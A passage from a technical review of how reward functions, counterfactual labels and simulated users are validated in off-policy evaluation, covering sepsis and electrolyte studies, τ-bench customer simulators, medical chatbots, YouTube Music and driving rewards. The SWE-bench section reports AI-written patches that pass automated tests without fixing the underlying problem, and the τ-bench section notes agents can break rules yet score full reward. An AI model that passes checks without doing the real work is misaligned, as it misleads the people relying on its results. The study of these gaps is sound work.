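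Perfect labels added as extra records did no better than chance at telling better policies from worse ones. Labels that assumed the wrong later decisions still improved on having no labels, but with them, 22% of the policies worse than the recorded one appeared at least as good as it. Correcting the labels reduced this to about 4%. The correction fits a patient model to the records, uses it to estimate the difference in reward between the later decisions the labels assumed and those of the policy being evaluated, and subtracts that difference from each label. It therefore depends on a fitted model, which the labels were supposed to help the hospital avoid.

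Even when Tang and Wiens gave the labels random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates stayed close to the ideal case because the errors largely averaged out. As they removed labels, the results moved gradually back towards those without labels. Predicting the missing labels with a model trained on the remaining ones slowed this decline.

The effective sample size was about 994 out of 1,000 both with perfect labels and with labels that assumed the wrong later decisions. Without labels, it was 77. A high effective sample size therefore does not indicate that the labels are accurate.

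No human labelled anything in these experiments. The systematic bias in the sepsis test came from assuming the wrong later decisions, so the test did not cover bias from a shared false belief about a drug. Tang and Wiens do not study how accurately doctors can judge treatments a patient did not receive, and leave that to future work.

### Where to put labels that may be wrong

A doubly robust estimate combines a model's predictions with a correction from reweighted records, so labels can be used in either part. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares using labels to train the model, to compute the correction, and for both, in problems with a single decision.

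The difference shows up if 20 of the 100 first-state patients had received B, with an average reward of 0.8. Experts label the other 80 and again overrate B, at 0.9. A model trained on the records and the labels predicts 0.88. The correction then compares this prediction with the 20 recorded rewards, each of which counts five times because clinicians gave B to a fifth of these patients:

$$0.88 + \frac{20 \times 5 \times (0.80 - 0.88)}{100} = 0.80$$

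Using the real records alone in the correction removed the experts' error. If the correction also uses the labels, with equal shares as before, the estimate for this state stays at 0.88, because the correction then mostly compares the model with the labels it was trained on.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased when the labels only train the model, however biased the labels are. The proof requires that the analyst know the clinicians' probabilities and that the records contain every action the target policy might take. The records can therefore cancel the experts' bias only where ordinary importance sampling would already be unbiased. In those cases, the labels can make the estimate more or less stable, depending on their quality. For a treatment that nobody tried, the estimate depends entirely on the labels. In the original example, nobody in the first state received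 B, so the records cannot correct the labels and the estimate stays at 0.65.

Mandyam's team tested the estimators in a simulator of phone prompts that encourage walking and in a sepsis simulator limited to one decision. Biased labels made the estimates worse than noisy labels did. The estimator that used labels only for training was the least affected, even when its reward model had the wrong form.

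The team also used real hospital records of potassium infusions, with labels from OpenAI's language model o1. With 100 labels, the training-only estimator had the lowest error and the reweighting method of Tang and Wiens had the highest, probably because the labels were inaccurate. The reward was still a laboratory proxy for success, namely whether the patient's potassium was in the normal range two hours after the dose.

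### Labels written by language models

In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) examine language-model labels more closely. They gave five models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a summary of a patient's condition and a paragraph of medical reference text. Each model predicted the patient's potassium or sodium level three hours after a dose the patient had not received. A fixed formula then converted the prediction into a reward.

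To create a difficult test, the team used patients on low doses as the records and patients on high doses as the target. The average reward of the high-dose patients served as the true value. Labels reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the team divided patients by sex instead, labels helped little because the two groups had received similar doses and the estimates were already accurate. The benefit levelled off after about 700 potassium labels and 500 sodium labels, once the data covered all the doses about equally. Averaging the potassium labels from o1 and o3-mini gave worse estimates than using o1's alone.

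The models could be checked only on doses that patients had received. For these doses, they classified levels as below, within or above the normal range with weighted F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. These scores may overstate accuracy for other doses, because a doctor's choice of dose reflects the patient's condition. For example, a small dose may mean that the doctor was worried about the kidneys, and that clue is misleading when a model predicts the effect of a dose the doctor rejected.

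The formula also limits what the labels can contribute. It gives a reward of 1 within the normal range, and outside it the reward is

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{\text{distance from the range}}{2.5}\right)^2\right)$$

With the usual potassium range of 3.5 to 5.0 milliequivalents per litre, a level of 2.5 scores 0.92, although it is low enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. A level of 7 scores 0.73, although it can stop the heart. Even a language model that predicted every level perfectly would score these emergencies as minor lapses. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only rewards based on a single measurement and that more complex outcomes need separate study.

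Newer models may predict laboratory results better, but untried treatments can also work in counter-intuitive ways, which is a harder problem. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on published findings from economics and social science, and found that they failed systematically on counter-intuitive cases. The same failure rate may not apply to medicine. Still, a policy may improve on current practice through choices that seem wrong to people who know that practice, and those choices need labels most.

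### Dividing a budget among annotators

A hospital may be able to buy a few labels from specialists or thousands from a language model. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) calculate how to divide the money between the two in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*. They use labels only to train the reward model, as *CANDOR* recommends, and assume that the records contain every action the target policy might take. Bad labels then increase the variance of the estimate without biasing it, so they aim to minimise that variance.

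For a single action in a single state, and leaving aside its interaction with other actions, the first label does no harm if

$$\varepsilon^2 \le (1-b)\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2 - \Delta\right)$$

Here ε is the annotator's average error, b is the probability that clinicians take the action, n is the number of records that contain it, and σ² is the variance of the real rewards. Δ is how much the variance of the labels exceeds σ².

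In the earlier example, 20 of 100 patients received B. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 80% succeed, σ² is 0.16. If labels vary as much as real outcomes, the first one helps unless the annotator's average error exceeds about 0.37. With an average error of 0.1, the formula from Xiang's team gives nine as the best number of labels, and 36 or more are worse than none. With only 20 patients, four of whom received B, every available label would help, because four records are a weaker basis for the model's prediction than 20.

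When labels vary more than real outcomes, a few labels can do harm even though many would help. Mixing sources can also help, because their errors partly cancel if specialists tend to underrate a treatment and a language model tends to overrate it. Compared with using no labels, the method reduced mean squared error in simulated tests by 20.58% on an artificial clinical problem and by 10.77% on an education problem with language-model labels.

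To apply the method, a hospital needs to know each annotator's average error and variability, which Xiang and colleagues would estimate in a pilot study. To measure the average error, the hospital must compare labels with real rewards for the same treatment, which is possible only if some patients received that treatment. For a treatment that nobody has tried, the hospital would have to guess the average error.

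The best labels for training a policy may not be the best for judging it. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found in *Which Rewards Matter?* that the most useful labels for training lay along the best courses of action or helped the policy recover after it departed from them. An evaluation also needs accurate rewards where the policy being judged makes mistakes and does not recover.

### Confidence intervals with generated data

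A hospital can also add whole simulated courses of treatment to its records. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because a flawed patient model can generate thousands of consistent but wrong results. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, propose two intervals that account for this error.

To estimate a policy's average value, the analyst splits the records in half, fits a patient model to one half and averages the simulated returns. The other half supplies a correction, which is the difference between the patients' reweighted returns and simulated returns from the same starting states. The analyst then swaps the halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two results. The width of the estimate's interval reflects variation in both the simulated returns and the correction, so a poor model tends to widen it.

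The second method is for patients who start in a particular state. It collects differences between real and simulated returns from similar starting points, reweights them to reflect the target policy, and adds their range to the simulated estimate. Combining these intervals across all starting states would give an impractically wide interval for the average, so the team developed a separate method for that.

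Mandyam's team reports that in tests on inventory management, robotics, sepsis and hospital records, the intervals consistently contained the true value, while those from earlier methods for using generated data did not. The guarantee for the average interval holds as the number of records grows, and again requires the records to contain the target policy's actions. The team caps very large weights, which introduces a bias that the theory does not cover.

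As with doubly robust estimation, neither interval protects against a wrong reward, because the same function scores the real and the simulated courses.

### Rewards learned from clinical notes

Doctors write judgements about their patients in discharge summaries. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used these to build a reward from 25,370 intensive-care stays. A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the patient died after a rapid or possibly preventable decline, and 2 means they died after a long or largely irreversible one. Scores of 3 to 5 mean the patient survived, with higher scores for better recoveries.

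The team then paired stays with different scores and trained a neural network to give the better stay a higher total reward. If R_i and R_j are the totals for two stays, the basic model of preference is

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}$$

so a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the first stay. Training also pushes the totals further apart when the scores differ more, and gives less weight to summaries with little information about sepsis.

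Tan and colleagues report that policies trained on this reward were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on outcome-based rewards, with similar mortality. These results come from past records, so they may be confounded. The reward itself could also be confounded, as in the stroke study, because patients who arrive sicker tend to have worse courses and lower scores.

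A summary covers the whole hospital stay, but the reward applies to four-hour steps within a window of at most 72 hours. The preferences constrain only the total reward for each stay, and different ways of dividing it among the steps may fit the preferences about equally well. A policy trained on the step rewards could therefore learn to favour a treatment that had nothing to do with the doctor's judgement. The ranking of deaths is also a value judgement. A patient whose death was unavoidable receives a better score than one whom doctors might have saved, which makes sense for judging care even though the outcome for both patients is the same.

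Three clinicians separately scored 150 of the summaries so that Tan's team could compare their scores with the language model's and with one another's. This tests whether different readers interpret a summary in the same way. If the summary omitted a complication or gave the wrong cause, the readers could all agree and still be wrong.

### What agreement among experts shows

Treatment varies in Gottesman's sepsis records, which suggests that doctors often disagree, but some of the variation reflects differences between patients that the states do not capture.

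Asking several doctors about the same patient avoids this problem, but the result still depends on what they are asked. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes a pilot study that measured separately whether three intensive-care consultants agreed with a dose and whether they found it acceptable. A doctor may accept either of two reasonable doses but would choose only one, so counting only exact agreement would treat many harmless differences as errors. Three participants were enough to try out the procedure but too few to establish how often consultants agree.

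Agreement with past decisions is easier to measure. Because its learned policy could not be tested on live patients, *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports several other measures, including how often the policy chose the clinician's recorded treatment. Agreement rates can expose a policy that makes bizarre recommendations, but they cannot show that a policy improves on past practice. Rewards inferred from clinicians' behaviour have the same limitation.

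Agreement on labels has a similar limit. Suppose each expert's label contains an error c that all the experts share and an individual error with variance σ². If the individual errors are independent, the mean squared error of the average of m labels is

$$c^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

If the experts' shared error is c = 0.1 and their individual error is σ = 0.2, one expert's label is typically wrong by 0.22, the average of four labels by 0.14 and the average of a hundred by 0.10. The spread among the labels depends only on σ. Close agreement therefore means that the individual errors are small, but the shared error could still be large.

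Doctors are likely to make the same errors as one another because they learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, and because their experience is confounded in the same way as the records. Agreement between expert labels and an off-policy estimate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since the same pattern of past treatment could have produced both.

Disagreement between experts is more informative than agreement, as it is with estimators, although two experts may differ only because they assumed different later decisions. A hospital can also test for shared errors by hiding known outcomes and asking its experts to predict them. This would measure the experts' accuracy on treatments that doctors gave, but the target policy's value may depend on treatments that doctors avoided.

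## Simulated users and automatic scoring

Having experts label every case takes time and money, so companies that build AI agents for customer service often automate the whole test. One language model plays the customer, the agent being tested tries to help, and a fixed rule or another language model scores the result. Both the simulator and the reward are assumed. The agent is the target policy, and its actions are the messages it sends and the changes it makes to the company's records.

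### One script and one correct ending

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent can read the company's rules and use software tools to look up and change records in a database. A language model, originally GPT-4, receives a short script and writes the customer's messages. It cannot see the database or the agent's tool use.

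In one script, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't make both the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

The reward for each conversation is either 0 or 1:

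$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the designers specified. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. For Mei Davis, the agent must record the return of the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card, and change nothing else. Its messages must include 54.04 and 41.64.

This rule is quick to apply and treats every agent alike, but it covers only part of good service. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the shop's rules by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, and still score 1. An agent that told Mei Davis she would save "about 54 dollars" would score 0.

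The rule also requires every script to have exactly one correct ending, so Yao's team ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each task, read the conversations and rewrote the script until they found no more ambiguity. Real customers often don't say which card they want to use, or change their minds halfway through. The scripts exclude much of this behaviour because the reward could not score it.

The main advantage of the design is that trials are easy to repeat. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on an average attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all of eight attempts was below 25%. A few trials with people would probably not reveal this inconsistency.

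When Yao's team removed the company's rules from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. A high score on the shop tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows written rules, since it can earn most of the reward by using common sense. Newer tests also use simulated customers. *T1-Bench* (2026), for example, covers more kinds of service but still runs without human participants.

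### How simulated customers differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 paid participants in the United States. Three separate groups each worked through all 165 tasks, giving 495 conversations. The team then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in the results came from the customers.

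The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more cooperative. The table compares GPT-4o's messages as a customer with those of the participants.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

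In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant sent fragments such as a name and a postcode, gave details only when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns.

Zhou and colleagues combined such comparisons in an index from 0 to 100. If a behaviour occurs at rate M in the simulator and H among people, its similarity score is

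$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The index averages six parts. Four cover the customer's behaviour: style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The other two measure how closely the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings match those obtained with people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

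More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Better instructions did not solve the problem either. Zhou's team instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to people's, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as they did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

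The index is a poor guide for a developer who only wants an accurate success rate. Zhou's team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success with each simulator and with people. The gap was 11.9 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 but only 8.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose index was 61.9. Groups of participants differed from one another by 8.1 points on the same measure, so much of the smaller gap could be chance. The behavioural scores can also be wrong, because the program that produces them matches words and patterns. For example, it counts "instead" as a change of approach even when nothing has gone wrong.

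### What this does to the agent's success rate

In 63.6% of conversations with human customers, the agent earned a reward of 1. Most general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%. The scoring rule was the same, so if the participants' behaviour is taken as real, the difference of up to about 14 points is simulator error. Simulated customers probably make the agent's job easier by supplying complete details and tolerating mistakes. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people gave rates below 63.6%, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the scripts.

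Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator can substantially change the result. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that tested last year's agent with the first simulator and this year's with the second could see an improvement of nearly 9 points even if the agent had not changed.

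Seshadri's team also recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. By construction, simulated success averaged 50% across the levels. With American participants, success averaged 45.2%. This was only 4.8 points lower because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out; the gap at individual levels averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

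Some of the error on the hardest tasks could come from the sorting. If an agent's true success rate on a task is one in five, it will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so tasks in the bottom level are likely to look harder than they are. The sorting doesn't explain the shortfall at the 60% level. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks with the same simulator, so chance in the sorting would tend to make tasks at that level look slightly too hard. With only three tasks per level, the size of either error is uncertain.

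The error also depended on how people spoke. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 or over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A single simulated customer produces one success rate for everyone, so a company would not learn that its agent serves some groups worse than others.

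### The reward and the customer's opinion

After each conversation, Zhou's participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated qualities such as efficiency and smoothness. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1.

The reward matched participants' judgements of success in only about 53% of conversations, while unrelated judgements with the same averages would match in 55%. Participants' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were also nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1. A company that compared only the averages would think the reward was sound, because participants judged about 68% of conversations successful, close to the reward's 63.6%.

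The reward is somewhat more accurate than these figures imply. Survey participants could answer that the agent had not completed the task because of a company policy, which it clearly explained. The reward was 1 in 81% of the conversations where they chose this answer, so the rule often scored a correct refusal as a success. Some of the 33% are probably refusals of this kind. Customers can also be satisfied with a result that is bad for the company, such as a refund the rules don't allow, and they may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record. Zhou and colleagues add that other researchers have found faults in some τ-bench tasks and their scoring.

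Another reason for the disagreement is that people depart from the script. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They attributed 40.0% of the simulated failures to the customer alone, compared with 62.2% of the failures with people. If a participant chooses a different lamp from the one in the script and the agent orders it correctly, the database no longer matches the specified ending. The reward is then 0, although a real shop would have made a sale to a satisfied customer. Simulated customers usually keep to the script, so tests that use only them will make the reward look more accurate than it is with people.

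Replacing the rule with a language model that rates the conversation introduces different errors. Zhou's team asked GPT-5.1 to complete the same survey as the participants. It rated the agent as more human-like than they did, by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Paid participants are also stand-ins

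Neither study included customers with real orders. Participants were paid to pursue someone else's goal, and they lost nothing if the agent refunded the wrong card. Real customers may be angrier and more persistent, or may give up sooner. They also know what they bought, whereas participants had to learn it from the instructions, so some of the confusion in these studies may come from the role-play.

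Zhou's team also removed conversations in which GPT-5 judged that a participant had played the role or answered the survey poorly. One author separately checked 51 conversations, of which GPT-5 had rejected 15, and considered 6 of those 15 acceptable. This screening removes careless work, but it may also remove some terse or erratic people who resemble real customers. In both studies, language models and people behaved differently when given the same script. Either group could differ from real customers by more or less than the two differ from each other.

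### Simulated patients and medical chatbots

The same problem arises when a language model plays a patient. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares model-generated patients, intended for training medical students, with people acting as patients. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly closely but differed in conversational style and emotional expression. The comparison covers only respiratory cases from one data set, and its human baseline is again people acting as patients rather than real patients.

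*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated patients could predict how well people would use a medical chatbot. In the study, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom read accounts of symptoms, then had to name relevant conditions and choose a response, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers in advance.

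When the researchers gave the three models the full account directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. GPT-4o then played the patient in 300 conversations with the models and named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them. It chose the right response in 57.3%, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people.

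The simulation also failed to show which cases people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing a response in one case than in another, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated results had no detectable relationship with people's results. Repeating the simulated conversations would add little, because in 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, simulated patients chose the right response in all ten attempts or in none.

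Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations between people and chatbots to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information needed for a correct answer, and the person added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but many participants did not include it in their answers. A patient simulator that relays the important symptoms and accepts the right suggestion would not reproduce either problem.

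The study took place in late 2024, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining symptoms they did not have. Still, simulated patients gave too favourable a result even compared with people working from the same written accounts.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming benchmarks show what automatic scoring can miss when there is no simulated user. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent tries to fix a reported problem in an existing software project and is rewarded if the changed code passes a set of automated tests. The code and tests run exactly as they would on a developer's computer, so the remaining question is whether passing the tests means the work is good.

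A project's maintainers decide whether to accept a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four experienced developers reviewed 296 changes, and many rejections were for code that did not solve the underlying problem rather than for poor style. In an earlier METR review, none of the four changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed their tests was acceptable, but four cases are too few to estimate a rate.

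*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, daily.dev's summary of the larger study, gives an average gap of 24 percentage points between test scores and acceptance rates. It also mentions weaker evidence that acceptance rates have improved more slowly than test scores. If so, the reward error is larger for newer agents, and comparing test scores would exaggerate their progress.

METR cautions against treating the rejected half as useless. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after getting comments. The study's agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current agents may have a different rejection rate.

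### When simulation predicted a launch

Simulated users were more successful in a Google study. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) examines the screen where new users of YouTube Music choose artists they like. The policy decides which artists to show next. Trying a bad policy on real people is risky because each person goes through this screen only once.

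Hsu's team trained neural networks on records of how earlier users behaved on this screen and what they listened to in the following weeks. Each simulated user has a set of favourite artists, and for each artist shown, selects or skips it and then continues or stops. The team used simulated users trained only on data from the old policy to test a new policy that favours artists the user is likely to select. They compared the results with a live experiment and, after the company adopted the new policy, with records of real use. The table shows changes relative to the old policy, with 95% confidence intervals.

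| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulated estimates were closer than the live ones to the results after launch, although the live experiment was too imprecise to rule out either. The evidence is stronger for artists shown, which fell clearly both in the simulation and after launch. For artists selected, all three intervals include zero. The comparison with the launch also depends on users' behaviour not having changed for other reasons in the meantime.

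The team then used simulation to choose which policies to test on real users. Each policy scored an artist by the predicted chance of selection plus λ times a measure of how much the artist would broaden the range of music covered. The existing policy used λ = 0.1. Of nine alternatives, 0.2 and 0.05 did best in simulation, so the team tested both on real users. They also tested 0.001 to check whether simulation could rule out a weak policy.

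Simulation ranked the three policies by number of artists selected in the same order as the full live test. This match is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ranking of three policies would be right one time in six. When Hsu and colleagues divided the live test into three shorter periods, only one period gave that order. The live results for the 0.2 and 0.05 policies were also almost identical, at +0.79% and +0.75%, with margins of error above one percentage point, so their true order is unknown. Simulation had predicted a gain of 2.35% for the 0.2 policy, about three times the measured gain. It did not reproduce the live order for the number of artists shown.

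Several conditions helped. The simulated users had learned from real people's responses to a similar policy, and the new policies were similar to it. The simulation ran on the same software as the real service, so it included the effects of other parts of the system. A user's choices were also much simpler than a customer's side of a conversation. Hsu and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to the variety of the training data and the similarity of the policies, and do not claim that the method would work for a very different policy.

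They also warn that some errors in the user model could go unnoticed. A live experiment will probably reveal that simulation overrated a policy, but developers may discard an underrated policy without testing it live. Hsu's team therefore recommends occasional live experiments with policies that look inferior in simulation.

The study tests the simulator much more thoroughly than the reward. Selecting artists is useful only if it leads to better recommendations, and the reported results do not show whether users enjoyed the music or kept using the service. A policy that showed only famous artists might get more selections but reveal little about each person's taste. The live experiment would not reveal this fault either, because it used the same measures as the simulation.

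## Checks that need no real trial

Before starting a live experiment, a developer can use existing records, simulated runs and some of the experts' time to look for faults in the reward and the simulator.

### Scoring one policy under several rewards

Often nobody knows the right reward, but people can agree on a range of defensible ones. In a *reward sweep*, the developer keeps the policy fixed, calculates its value under many rewards from that range, and compares each value with that of current practice under the same reward.

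Suppose a simulator predicts that a learned heparin policy would cause four fewer clots and two more major bleeds per 1,000 patients than clinicians' practice. If a bleed is k times as bad as a clot, the policy's advantage, in units of one clot, is

$$4 - 2k$$

If doctors think k lies between 0.5 and 3, the advantage ranges from +3 to −2. The average over that range is +0.5, which looks like a small improvement, but the worst case is a clear loss. Reporting only the average would hide that the decision depends on k. The break-even point, k = 2, is often the most useful result, because doctors can discuss whether a bleed is more than twice as bad as a clot without agreeing on an exact figure.

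A sweep needs little computing. When the reward is a weighted sum of outcomes, the developer can count each outcome once and then apply any weights to the counts. The worst case over a set of ranges always occurs where every weight is at one end of its range, so ten uncertain weights require only 1,024 calculations. But the records or the simulator must include each outcome separately, so a heparin study that scored only the clotting test could not run this sweep.

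The policy fails if its advantage changes sign within the plausible range, as happened to many of the ventilator policies described earlier. A policy that passes could still cause harm that none of the rewards account for. The result also depends on the estimated counts, and the 14 reward designs in the stroke study showed that changing the reward can shift an estimate for reasons unrelated to values.

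### Cases with an obvious answer

People who cannot write down a good reward can often say which of two outcomes is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this ability into a test that compares two journeys. In one, the car drives normally and crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, so a sound reward should give it the higher total.

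Knox's team examined 19 publications on learned driving and studied ten of them closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. The team could calculate nine of the ten rewards for both a drive that ends in a crash and a car that stays parked. Under seven of those nine, the crash scored higher than staying parked. The check takes a few minutes of arithmetic and requires no trained policy.

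The two remaining rewards ranked the journeys correctly but failed a stricter test, which asks how much risk a reward allows. A developer picks a bad outcome, a safe default and a good outcome, then finds the probability p of the good outcome at which gambling and playing safe score the same:

$$G_{\text{safe}} = p\,G_{\text{good}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{bad}}$$

Here G is the total reward for a journey. If arriving scores +100, staying parked 0 and crashing −100, then p is one half, and driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever the car arrives more often than it crashes. On a 10-kilometre route, if every crash happens halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 15 kilometres. Raising the crash penalty to 10,000 lowers that rate to one every 1,005 kilometres.

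Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for the nine rewards and compared it with rough estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would have been acceptable.

One defence of lenient rewards is that a program penalised too heavily for each crash may learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox's team suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the driving improves. The defence applies only to training, because a developer who trains with a lenient reward can still evaluate the finished policy with a strict one.

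The same test works on the glucose formula from the insulin study. An hour at 200 mg/dL scores −0.40. An hour at 160 scores 0.2 and one at 70 scores −1, so an even chance of 160 or 70 also averages −0.40. The formula therefore treats a dose that holds the patient at 200 as equal to a dose with even odds of 160 or 70. Doctors who would refuse that gamble think the formula penalises 70 too lightly compared with 200. Yet the formula also seemed too harsh on a reading of 100, which it scores below 200. A straight line from 140 down to 70 cannot meet both objections, but a curve that stayed nearly flat down to about 100 and then dropped steeply could.

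Knox's other checks concern how developers built the reward. In 13 of the 19 publications, developers rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, rather than the results of good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a driver from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Other warning signs are outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice. Penalising both collisions and repair bills counts some of the same damage twice.

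All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the program behaved acceptably. This removes obvious faults, but it may fit the reward to one learning method and one training period. If a trained policy does something odd, Knox and colleagues recommend taking a recorded run, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions with the reward. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. A company could do this with a support conversation in which the agent closed the case too soon.

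A reward passes if it ranks the chosen cases correctly. Easy cases are useful because people agree on them, but for that reason they cannot show whether the reward is right about close decisions, where a learned policy and current practice usually differ.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing rewards case by case is slow, and a learned reward may be a neural network that nobody can read. Researchers have therefore looked for a single number that measures how much two rewards differ. The simplest is the correlation between their scores, but shaping can change every score, and with it the correlation, without changing which policy is best.

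Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance in 2020 called *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), which removes the effect of shaping first. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from a data set. The added terms are the average rewards for leaving s′, for leaving s, and for moves in general. If someone has shaped R with a potential, the same potential appears in these averages with the opposite sign and cancels. EPIC then finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and converts it into a distance from 0 to 1:

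$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards doesn't change when either is shaped, multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. EPIC pairs states at random, whether or not a move between them is possible, which is why Wulfe and colleagues objected to its use on learned rewards. Their alternative, the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment, so most of the moves it scores could occur. But it doesn't measure how the rewards differ on moves far from the data, and it assumes that the environment will behave the same way after release.

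Wulfe's team compared the two distances on two tasks, avoiding bouncing balls in a game and controlling a simulated robot arm. In each task they learned one reward from direct scores and another from comparisons, measured how far each was from the true reward, and trained policies on both. The distances below come from data collected with random actions.

| Task and source of the reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of the trained policy |
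|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, direct scores | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls, comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
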